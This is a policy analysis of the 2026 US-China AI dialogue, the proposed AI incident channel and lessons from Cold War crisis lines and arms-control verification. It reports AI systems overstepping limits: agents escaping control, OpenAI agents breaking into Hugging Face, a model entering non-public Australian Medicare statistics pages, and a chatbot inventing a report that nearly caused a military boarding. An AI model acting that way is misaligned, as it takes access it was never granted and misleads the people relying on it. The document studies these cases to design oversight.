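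On 20 September, He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of trade with the United States, met Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York for their teams' eighth round of trade consultations. According to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, China's commerce ministry said they had discussed tariff cuts, the extension of an earlier trade deal, the trade council and a similar body for investment. The ministry added that He Lifeng and Bessent had held the first AI dialogue within the trade mechanism. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) mentioned AI in a single sentence at the end.

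Bessent gave more detail the next day, telling CNBC that the two sides had agreed to set up a formal dialogue, including an emergency line, and would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported. He hoped to start work on protocols for the main dangers, such as AI agents that escape control and non-state groups that use AI for hacking. He also blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in and said that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

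At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and called for humans to stay in control of AI. Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) reports that Trump agreed the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) emphasises Trump's resistance to curbs. Both accounts can be right, because Trump seems to want to discuss the dangers without accepting limits on American developers.

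The two governments announced the dialogue a day apart. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) came out late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese State Council's text followed on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages of both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
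| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

The sentences match so closely that negotiators must have agreed on most of the wording. Neither passage names the agencies that would take part or defines an incident.

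The name given to the technology could affect which incidents the channel covers. Berkowitz reported that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use the term. In Washington the term now means any AI, while most specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which do not yet exist. If a bank's ordinary AI agent deleted its customers' accounts, an official who read the term literally could argue that the channel did not apply.

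### Two agendas for November

The fullest Chinese description of what should come next is in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It cites people close to the Chinese negotiating team, who explain that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian then suggests three subjects based on its own view of what was realistic, so they are a guide to thinking in Beijing more than a formal agenda.

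Bessent described the American plans again on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times. His September interview and November speech overlap with the Chinese list only in part:

| Subject | Bessent | Yuyuan Tantian |
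|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Agents that escape control; non-state attackers | Shared categories and grades of risk; a common meaning of "major risk" |
| Incidents | A direct channel for serious ones | What to report, how soon, what to share, and what follows if a government fails to report |
| Testing before release | Exchange of best practices | Not among its three subjects |
| Other countries | Not mentioned | More of them should have a say |

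Yuyuan Tantian argues that the two governments have to define major risk before they can coordinate anything else. Their current approaches differ widely. China's official framework takes account of how widely people use an AI system, while the American threshold depends only on hacking ability. A shared list of examples might be quicker to agree on than a shared scale. For example, each side could identify which of ten real incidents from 2026 it would have wanted to hear about.

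The Chinese account proposes stricter rules on incidents than Bessent did, with deadlines for reporting and some consequence for a government that stays silent. It argues that without reports there will be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. This is a good argument for reporting near misses as well as disasters, though each side would be reluctant to document its own companies' failures for a rival.

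The third Chinese subject is the least promising, because Washington is unlikely to let a two-country dialogue lead to worldwide rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes how far apart the leaders still were in November.

Yuyuan Tantian also spoke to Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could go first because the federal government might move slowly. California has signed non-binding climate agreements with Chinese ministries, and its frontier AI law already requires developers to report serious incidents, so it could at least offer a format for reports. But the US Constitution bars states from making binding agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent, and California has no access to the NSA's knowledge of hacking.

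### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. American accounts of what they agreed about AI vary. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he told reporters that they had agreed to draw up safety rules together (Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026)).

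Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier in the same interview, he had said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes. A rule for major operations might cover the order to begin an air campaign, while a rule for every decision would also cover a missile-defence system that has to react in seconds.

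Either version goes well beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, and would need much more institutional support. Armed forces use AI in thousands of places, and someone would have to define a major operation and decide how much a human must do to count as involved. Without an agreed text, Chinese officers cannot know which of Bessent's two versions the Americans think they accepted.

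It is unclear whether the round of the dialogue due in November took place. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would hold it in Shenzhen, so the leaders' meeting may have included or replaced it. But AsiaOne's report on Bessent's interview after the trip mentions no separate session. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month and did not say that it had happened. As far as is publicly known, neither government has named delegates for the round or announced a decision on testing, grades of risk or the staffing of the incident channel. The leaders' next chance to press the matter is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

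### Running AI talks through trade officials

Unlike the Geneva delegations, Bessent and He have high rank and a reason to keep meeting. Their teams meet every few months to discuss tariffs and farm purchases, whatever happens on AI. The Geneva meeting took six months to arrange, whereas the New York conversation led to a published agreement within a week. He Lifeng also attended the White House summit, along with Wang Yi, the foreign minister, and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Bessent led the American response to Mythos, so he already knows how a frontier model can threaten banks.

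The drawback is that AI gets only the time left over from trade. When He, Bessent and Greer spoke by video on 6 November, less than two weeks before the Shenzhen summit, the Chinese summary covered trade and did not mention AI (Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026)). Official summaries leave a lot out, but AI evidently wasn't the main subject. Trade bodies can also be slow to start. The leaders agreed on the trade council in May, and it first met on 13 November, BigGo Finance reported. At that pace, an AI working group agreed in September would first meet in March 2027, and several new generations of models will probably be on sale by then.

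Trade officials also can't do the technical work. Bessent and He can agree that escaped agents are dangerous, but neither can judge whether a model that broke out of a weak test environment warrants a warning. They would need testers from both countries to meet in person. The American testers work for the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick, whose views on chips have differed from Bessent's. The best Chinese testers work in laboratories and institutes outside the trade mechanism.

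Finally, a trade dispute could stop the AI talks. The tariff truce has been extended from 10 November to January. If it collapses, the officials responsible for discussing an AI accident will also be threatening each other with tariffs. There is a diplomatic precedent in China's suspension of nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

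Bessent and He could sensibly stay in charge of the mandate and give the work to a small technical group that meets on its own schedule. The leaders could instruct the group to continue even if the trade talks stop. Either leader could still cancel that instruction, but this would take a deliberate decision, whereas an item at the bottom of a trade agenda can be dropped because a meeting ran late.

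### Talks between experts

Unofficial dialogues, which diplomats call "track two" to distinguish them from talks between governments, filled some of the gap between Geneva and New York. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run one on AI and security since 2019. In 2023, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts privately in Geneva, the Financial Times reported. Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao.

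At unofficial meetings, researchers can work out ideas before a government is willing to endorse them. At the scientists' meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. One was that an AI should not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Both official agendas for 2026 include loss of control, although this doesn't prove that the officials got the idea from the scientists. Researchers can also criticize a test or call their own country's companies careless, which would be awkward for a diplomat.

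Experts outside government also keep relationships going when officials change. Several of the Chinese participants have advised Beijing for years, and an American who met them in 2019 may still know whom to contact. Developers can take part too, and they know things about their models that neither government does.

But none of these people can commit a government to anything, whether sending a warning, sharing a classified test result or delaying a release. A Chinese professor who says that Beijing is open to an idea may be passing on a message or expressing a personal hope, and Americans often have no way to tell which. People who attend safety conferences also tend to worry more about safety than officials who don't, so an agreement among them can make the two governments look closer than they are. The scientists' red line on self-improvement, for example, came with no test for deciding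 when a model has crossed it. Officials with access to unreleased models would have to develop one.

### Chip controls and the case for narrow talks

American opponents of the dialogue, such as the former official Chris McGuire, fear that Beijing will use it to weaken chip controls. There is good evidence that Beijing links the dialogue to the controls. Its delegation in Geneva protested against American restrictions, and the Chinese side did so again in the video call on 6 November. Six days later, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while limiting high-tech exports to China.

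Putting trade officials in charge makes such a bargain easier. Bessent can offer tariff cuts and argue for looser export licences in the same week he discusses AI accidents. A president who wants a successful summit may be tempted to treat all three as one package.

So far the talks have not produced that result. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, but Xi still met Trump. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line". This is only one episode, Bessent had an interest in looking tough, and nobody outside the administration knows whether it would have acted earlier or gone further without a summit to protect.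 But the episode shows that the two governments can discuss AI while Washington tightens controls.

The danger of concessions also depends on what the talks are for. If Washington badly wants a broad agreement and Beijing doesn't, Beijing can demand concessions in return. A narrow exchange between testers gives Beijing much less leverage. If the Americans proposed only to compare test results for an open model such as Kimi K3, and the Chinese demanded better chips as a condition of attending, the Americans could cancel and lose very little.

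Both governments could still use such an exchange to claim progress while their companies release whatever they like. Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" works only if each government is doing something at home worth comparing.

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar writing in Caixin, wants the dialogue to take up what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because a warning about an incident comes only after something has gone wrong. Pre-release requirements are a better long-term subject than the ones both governments have listed, but Washington can't yet promise much on them because its review of new models is voluntary. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent proposed could start without a change in American law, but he would need to say which office will send the testers, and He Lifeng would need to name the Chinese institute that will receive them.

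## The incident channel and the crisis lines that preceded it

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to establish the incident channel for situations where a government has just found an unknown AI agent inside its computers. Stricter duties before release would not help a government at that point. Each country's published version of the agreement is one sentence long and commits the two countries only to establishing the channel.

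### What the two governments have left open

American descriptions of the channel have shifted. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on 20 September Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Five days later, the White House text mentioned only "SI incidents" and omitted the national security condition. By November, according to EconoTimes, Bessent was speaking of serious incidents involving a country's own models.

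These versions cover different events. If a criminal gang downloaded the weights of a Chinese model and used the model to shut down hospitals in Texas, Washington would call this a national security event. But the Chinese developer might know nothing about it, and Beijing could argue that China is no longer responsible for reporting on a model once it runs on a gang's own computers.

Public documents do not specify who staffs the channel, what counts as an incident, how to respond to an alert, or what evidence a warning must contain. They also set no deadline, beyond a general expectation of speed. In late September, a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu said the main disagreement was over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. According to the commentary, Beijing wanted an equal say so that Washington could not set the definition alone.

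Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. A military AI error could be handled through either the AI channel or the military one. The Huxiu commentary recounts a CNN report of such an error in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An analyst with American special operations forces used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and saw that it was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment.

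Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the tech world is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to pay attention to this near miss. A channel limited to runaway agents would not have covered it, because the chatbot only made something up and people believed it. But if the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would have needed to learn very quickly that a mistaken report had caused it.

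According to EconoTimes's summary, Christopher LaRoche argues more broadly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Such a mistake is plausible because an escaped agent and a state hacker may exploit the same flaw from the same rented server, and the victim's logs record what the intruder did but not who wanted it done.

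If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders could have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to the American and Chinese specialists in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) notes that American nuclear policy since 2022 has left room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks.

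Shared criteria would also make silence informative. Suppose both governments have promised to report any AI agent that enters the other's official networks. If Beijing finds one and hears nothing by the deadline, it knows Washington is either unaware of the agent or unwilling to admit to it. Without such a promise, Beijing can't conclude anything from the silence.

### Why Moscow's lines worked and Beijing's often didn't

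| Line | From agreement to operation | What it carries | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | 20 June to 30 August 1963 | Written messages between leaders | Leaders used it in several crises, starting in 1967 |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 15 September 1987 to 1 April 1988 | Notices in fixed formats | Routine use for decades |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | Adopted 26 September 1986, in force 27 October 1986 | Facts about a release of radiation | Regular exercises; Japan reported on Fukushima in 2011 |
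| Beijing–Washington hotline | 1998 | Calls between leaders | No answer in the crises of 1999 and 2001 |
| US–China Defense Telephone Link | 2008 | Calls between defence officials | Dormant in 2022 and 2023 |

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, during which one long message from Khrushchev took the Americans nearly 12 hours to receive and decode. The hotline was originally a pair of teleprinters. Each government wrote in its own language, and the written messages gave the other time to translate carefully and left an exact record. Operators tested the line every hour.

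In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading towards the ship to investigate. An AI channel would similarly need to carry explanations of things that the other government can see but may misread.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers work below the level of leaders. Officers are on duty day and night to receive the notices that arms agreements require. Notice of a missile test, for example, must arrive at least 24 hours beforehand and give the date, launch area and target area. Each type of notice has a fixed format, so an officer can quickly translate it and see if something is missing. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that a State Department official directs the American centre and a senior military officer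 is the deputy. The Russian centre belongs to the defence ministry, so the two countries don't have to house their centres in the same kind of agency.

This routine has continued even when relations were very bad. Washington and Moscow exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START nuclear treaty before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. It still announced missile launches under an older agreement, and in November 2024 it used the centres to warn Washington shortly before firing a new type of missile at Ukraine.

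The two governments also began using the centres for cyber incidents in 2013. Three years later, the Obama administration reportedly used that arrangement to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Moscow received the warning, but the two governments could not use the line to establish whether the accusation of interference was true.

The Soviet Union did not publicly admit the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 until a Swedish power station detected the radiation more than two days later. In response, governments agreed five months later on the nuclear accident convention, which requires a country to notify others "forthwith" if an accident could send dangerous radiation across a border. The country must first report the time, place and nature of the accident, then give details of the cause and the release as they become available. Every member must also have a contact point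 that is always reachable. The United States and China both belong to the convention, so they have already accepted these duties for another technology.

The lines between Washington and Beijing have a much worse record. Karson and Koh report that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the defence link require 48 hours' notice, and China left it unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

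Some of this was deliberate. Karson and Koh describe the silence of 2022 as part of a broader display of displeasure, in which China also cancelled several sets of military talks. Chinese strategists have long argued that crisis lines encourage American forces to operate close to China by making it safer to do so. But a specialist interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) thinks Beijing prefers private, direct contact when it is worried about escalation. That preference is consistent with the silence if Beijing was more angry than worried in those crises.

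The lines with Moscow benefited from regular traffic. A duty officer who handles notices every week doesn't need a minister's permission to read one more, whereas answering a rare call from the American defence secretary is a political act. Written notices help for the same reason, since Beijing can receive and use one without appearing to drop a grievance. An AI channel should therefore carry ordinary messages from the start, perhaps a weekly test and a monthly summary of minor incidents. Karson and Koh also recommend routine use, and want civilian agencies to run the channel because military contacts are the first to be disrupted in a dispute.

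Washington and Beijing have already lost some time. The Moscow hotline was working ten weeks after its agreement was signed, but in the ten weeks since the September agreement, neither government has publicly named an office to run the AI channel. The comparison is a little unfair because the hotline's founders didn't have to define an incident, but the two governments don't need that definition to send a test message.

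Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end of the channel with help from the Commerce Department's testing centre, while the Chinese foreign ministry runs the other end with the internet regulator, the CAC. The State Department makes sense for this role because it already has a round-the-clock watch office, which a small testing centre would struggle to staff. However, Treasury and the Chinese trade team control the dialogue and would need some persuading.

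### Which incidents should cross the threshold

A channel that carried every AI mishap would be useless. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 306 cases of AI systems acting outside human control in July 2026, according to the Huxiu commentary. That is about ten a day, and many were probably trivial.

Karson and Koh propose a high threshold for an AI incident. It must be a single event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They would exclude gradual problems, such as a model that slowly gets worse at its job, and attacks that clearly came from a government.

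Their definition works for disasters but misses the danger that worries LaRoche. An AI agent that quietly enters a defence ministry's network may damage nothing and still look like espionage. A second trigger would cover this: a government should report when it learns that an AI system from its country has entered the other's official networks or critical infrastructure without permission. Three events of 2026 show the difference:

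| Event | Needs an urgent, large-scale response? | Unauthorised entry into another country's official or critical systems? |
|---|---|---|
| June: an OpenAI model enters non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service | No | Yes |
| July: OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Unclear at first | No, the company is American |
| Spring: a chatbot's error almost leads to the boarding of a Chinese ship | Only if the boarding goes ahead | No |

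The Hugging Face case is the hardest to classify. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) puts the number of agents at 700. Chinese developers publish models on the platform, and people worldwide download them. If the agents had planted malicious code in a popular model, the damage could have spread to China within hours. Nobody could have ruled this out on the first day, so the rules should allow the sender to give notice of a possible incident and withdraw the notice later.

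The cargo ship case belongs on the military line, but whoever answers it must be able to reach someone who understands AI. The same applies to an example from Lawfare in which an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The Chinese navy would want to know whether the drone was lost or attacking, and how soon its operators expected to regain control.

### The Medicare intrusion as a test case

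The Australian incident is a good test of a notification procedure because the developer and the victim were in different countries. OpenAI said that a model got into non-public parts of the statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients.

EconoTimes reports that the intrusion happened in June, but does not give the day OpenAI noticed it. The Australian agency could in principle have seen the access in its own logs immediately, though the logs would not have shown that it came from an AI model in a training exercise. The American government had no sure way to know until OpenAI told it. No federal law requires developers to report such an event. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Its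 definition of such an incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so reading some unpublished health statistics would probably not qualify.

Now suppose that the model had entered the statistics service of a Chinese ministry, and that the channel was working. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident and most other operators four. Beijing could therefore learn of the intrusion before Washington did. The times below are invented, but they are realistic for companies and agencies that react promptly:

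| Hours after entry | What happens | What each side knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model reaches the non-public pages | Nobody has noticed |
| 5 | The ministry finds the intruder and alerts the CAC | Beijing knows about the intrusion but not the cause |
| 8 | OpenAI's monitoring flags the model; staff stop it and save the logs | OpenAI knows the cause |
| 12 | OpenAI calls the American duty officer | Washington knows what OpenAI has told it |
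| 15 | Washington sends the first message | Beijing has an explanation |
| 16 | Beijing confirms receipt and names a technical contact | Testers on both sides can talk |

For ten hours, Beijing knows that somebody is in its systems but has no explanation. Washington is responsible for only three of those hours. The other seven pass before OpenAI calls Washington, so better monitoring inside the company and a duty to report quickly would help more than faster diplomacy.

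Washington needs most of its three hours to check OpenAI's account. The duty officer has to ask the testing centre whether the account is technically credible, and the NSA whether releasing it would cause harm. The NSA might have its own secret operation in the same network, so the message should explain only what OpenAI's model did, without promising that no other American is there.

A first message could follow the nuclear centres' practice of fixed fields:

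- **Event:** an AI system under test at an American company entered a Chinese government computer system without permission.
- **Time:** when the access began and ended.
- **Identification:** the service it entered, and the internet addresses from which it connected.
- **Current state:** the company has stopped the test and cut the system off from the internet.
- **Known effects:** the system read non-public pages; there is no sign so far that it changed anything.
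- **Government role:** no American agency directed this system's actions.
- **Next contact:** a named technical official, and a fuller report within 24 hours.

The message leaves out the model's design, the instructions it received and the methods OpenAI used to detect it. It is harder to decide how much to say about the flaw that let the model in. If the ministry set up its website badly, Washington can explain the mistake and help fix it. If the flaw is in software that millions use, a full description would give Chinese hackers a way into other systems. In that case, Washington could suggest a temporary defence and give the details to the software's maker first.

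Chinese officials can check part of the message against their own logs. If the times and addresses match, and the activity stopped when Washington said it did, they know the sender has found the real source. This doesn't prove the intrusion was an accident, since American spies could send an identical message after getting caught. A prompt warning would still be more convincing than an explanation sent after a Chinese complaint, especially if the warning reached Beijing before anyone there had noticed the intrusion.

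On receiving the message, Beijing should save its logs, look for other systems the agent may have entered and postpone any retaliation until the fuller report arrives. The two sides could review the case a month later. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose such reviews as part of a standing dialogue that would also include shared definitions, routine exchanges and notification procedures. They model the dialogue on the agreement under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea. China cancelled a round of those talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Incident reviews may also lapse in a dispute, so the emergency line should not depend on them.

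### Reasons to report and reasons to hide

A government that reports an incident pays a cost, C, in embarrassment and in information given to a rival. If it stays silent, there is a probability p that the other government finds out anyway, and being caught then does extra damage, L. Reporting is the better choice when

pL > C

If being caught hiding an incident would harm a government five times as much as admitting it, the government should report whenever the chance of discovery is above 20%. After Chernobyl that chance was close to 100%, because nobody could stop the radiation from reaching Sweden. If an American AI agent enters a well-monitored Chinese ministry, the chance might be 50%, so Washington should report. If the agent escapes from its test environment but never leaves the company's network, the chance may be below 1%.

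The channel would therefore mostly carry incidents that the victim had a fair chance of discovering. Near misses inside companies would stay hidden, although they could teach both countries the most about how models escape. Yuyuan Tantian's proposed penalty for silence would raise L but have little effect on incidents that nobody else is likely to discover. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September agreement also has no enforcement or verification. Lonergan sees the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other.

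Before a government can decide whether to report an incident to another government, the developer has to decide whether to tell its own. Reporting could lead to lost customers, lawsuits and perhaps an order from Washington. Any company that remembers how quickly the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline in June will think carefully before telling the same government about an escaped agent.

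Companies do sometimes report their own incidents. Al-Sayed notes that some of the year's hacking incidents became known only because developers disclosed them, in some cases months later. A developer may fear that a victim or an employee will reveal the incident first, or may want credit for honesty. But the channel has to work within hours, so a disclosure that takes months comes too late.

Al-Sayed concludes that a channel copied from the nuclear centres is pointless without regulation of AI companies. Governments knew what their own missiles were doing, but private developers hold the facts about frontier models. Karson and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped, but would start the channel anyway because building it takes time and a crisis may come first. They have the better case on timing. Even without new laws, the channel could carry reports of military mistakes and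 of incidents that companies volunteer, as well as questions from a government that has found something strange in its networks.

The incident channel would work much better if developers had to tell their own government within hours when a model entered somebody else's systems. Congress could make this duty easier to accept by borrowing from aviation. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA have usually avoided a penalty. Congress could similarly protect developers from fines for accidental intrusions they report within 12 hours, while leaving them liable for the damage and for anything they conceal.

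## The Cold War inspection agencies and the verification of AI agreements

The planned incident channel gives neither government a way to check what the other reports. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they began to limit nuclear weapons in 1972. Over the next 16 years they created a joint commission to discuss compliance and then agencies to inspect each other's missile bases.

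### The Standing Consultative Commission

In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, and an interim agreement that limited launchers for those missiles. Each government watched the other with satellites and other remote sensors, and judged for itself whether the other was complying. Satellite pictures are often ambiguous, so in December the two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss questions about compliance.

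Under the founding agreement, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972), each side had a commissioner, a deputy and as much staff as it wanted. The two sides met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. The commission's first job was to work out how each side should dismantle surplus weapons. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), this took three sessions, from May 1973 to June 1974.

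The American commissioner had little freedom. If intelligence analysts saw something suspicious, officials from several agencies studied it, and the president decided whether to raise it in Geneva. This account comes from *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the declassified transcript of a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing.

Neither side could publish the commission's proceedings without the other's consent. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the senators that this privacy made the exchanges fairly candid. His predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, added that the two sides could clear up an ambiguous activity before outsiders called it a violation. The American government still told several congressional committees what the commission had agreed.

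The commission settled many of the questions it handled. In 1973 the Americans noticed new Soviet silos that might have been illegal missile launchers. The Soviets said they were control posts, later intelligence supported this, and the Americans closed the case in 1977. The Soviets complained that large shelters over American missile silos blocked their satellites' view. The Americans said the shelters were only for bad weather, but cut their size by almost half and stopped using them in 1979. In 1976 the Soviets admitted, before the Americans raised the issue, that they were late in dismantling 41 old launchers. They agreed to finish dismantling them before any more submarines with replacement launchers began sea trials.

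The commission did worse when the agreement was vague. The interim agreement restricted "heavy" missiles, but the two sides had never agreed how big a heavy missile was. The Americans announced their own definition on the last day of the talks, and the Soviets rejected it and later deployed a missile that exceeded it. The commission couldn't settle the matter, so negotiators had to write a definition into the next treaty. The US–China incident channel could have the same problem, because neither government has publicly defined an incident.

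The commission's best-known failure concerned a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outwards, because one further inland could help guide a national missile defence. In July 1983 an American satellite spotted the huge radar under construction. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviets to stop work, but his counterpart called the charge "groundless", according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviets insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but their representatives eventually conceded in the commission that it would do this badly.

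The dispute over the radar lasted six years. American officials told Moscow that it would be hard to conclude a treaty on long-range missiles while the radar stood, and in September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it. The next month his foreign minister told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation" of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

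Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, had argued during the dispute that the commission was "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities", while "the problem is violations" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*). He was right that the commission could not force Moscow to act, but *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) gives it some credit for the result because its talks helped both sides reach a common understanding of the facts.

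By contrast, a later dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, went unaddressed for years in the commission responsible for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Washington raised the issue in 2013, but the commission did not formally meet about it until late 2016. The Americans never gave Russia their full evidence, and the treaty ended in 2019. Better procedure might not have saved it, since by then neither government was very committed to it.

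### The On-Site Inspection Agency

The treaty that ended in 2019 was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. It banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy them. The United States had no agency for this work, so it created one, the On-Site Inspection Agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspection Agency and INF Treaty Chronology* and other pages in the same history give these dates:

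| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty |
| 15 January 1988 | Reagan orders the Defense Department to set up the agency |
| 26 January | The department issues its charter |
| 8 February | The first 40 staff arrive at temporary offices |
| Mid-March | The agency has identified 200 inspectors |
| April to June | Staff rehearse inspections at all 31 American missile sites |
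| 27 May | The Senate approves the treaty by 93 votes to 5 |
| 1 July | The first American inspectors arrive in Moscow |

The whole process took less than seven months, partly because a presidential directive and a departmental charter were enough to create the agency. Its staff could therefore prepare while the Senate was still considering the treaty that would give them the right to enter Soviet bases.

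Officials disagreed about where to put the agency. The Defense Nuclear Agency already had staff to support the 200 inspectors, 200 escorts for Soviet visitors and 200 aircrew they expected to need. But an office within it might have struggled to get people and money from the armed services. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon chose a separate agency and had the Defense Nuclear Agency supply its logistics.

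The new agency borrowed nearly all its other staff. Most of the staff came from the armed services, including Russian linguists, former attachés and officers who had commanded missile units. The three deputy directors came from the arms control agency, the State Department and the FBI, which was responsible for counterintelligence. The director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, chose each team leader himself. His teams would be out of contact inside the Soviet Union, and he had no time to write detailed guidance, so he looked for "somebody whose judgment I could trust" (Federation of American Scientists' *Setting Up An Agency*). The people who had negotiated the treaty taught the first training course. The agency was still badly understaffed that spring, and 60-hour weeks were normal.

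Counts of the early inspections differ. The chronology lists 133 American inspections in the first 60 days, while another page from the Federation of American Scientists lists 114 at 129 sites. The Soviets made 31. Over the treaty's 13 years of inspections, the United States made 540 and its treaty partners 311, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles in the first three years.

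Each country could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's factories. Two railcars carrying missiles once left the Soviet plant in Votkinsk without going through the Americans' X-ray machine, over the American inspectors' objections. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and the two governments sent a team of experts to the plant to find a solution.

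The two sides took most procedural problems to the treaty's joint commission, the Special Verification Commission, which first met in June 1988. It let inspections begin under provisional rules and finished the full set of rules in December 1989, almost 18 months after the first inspection. Its discussions were confidential, but documents recording its results were public unless both sides agreed otherwise (Federation of American Scientists).

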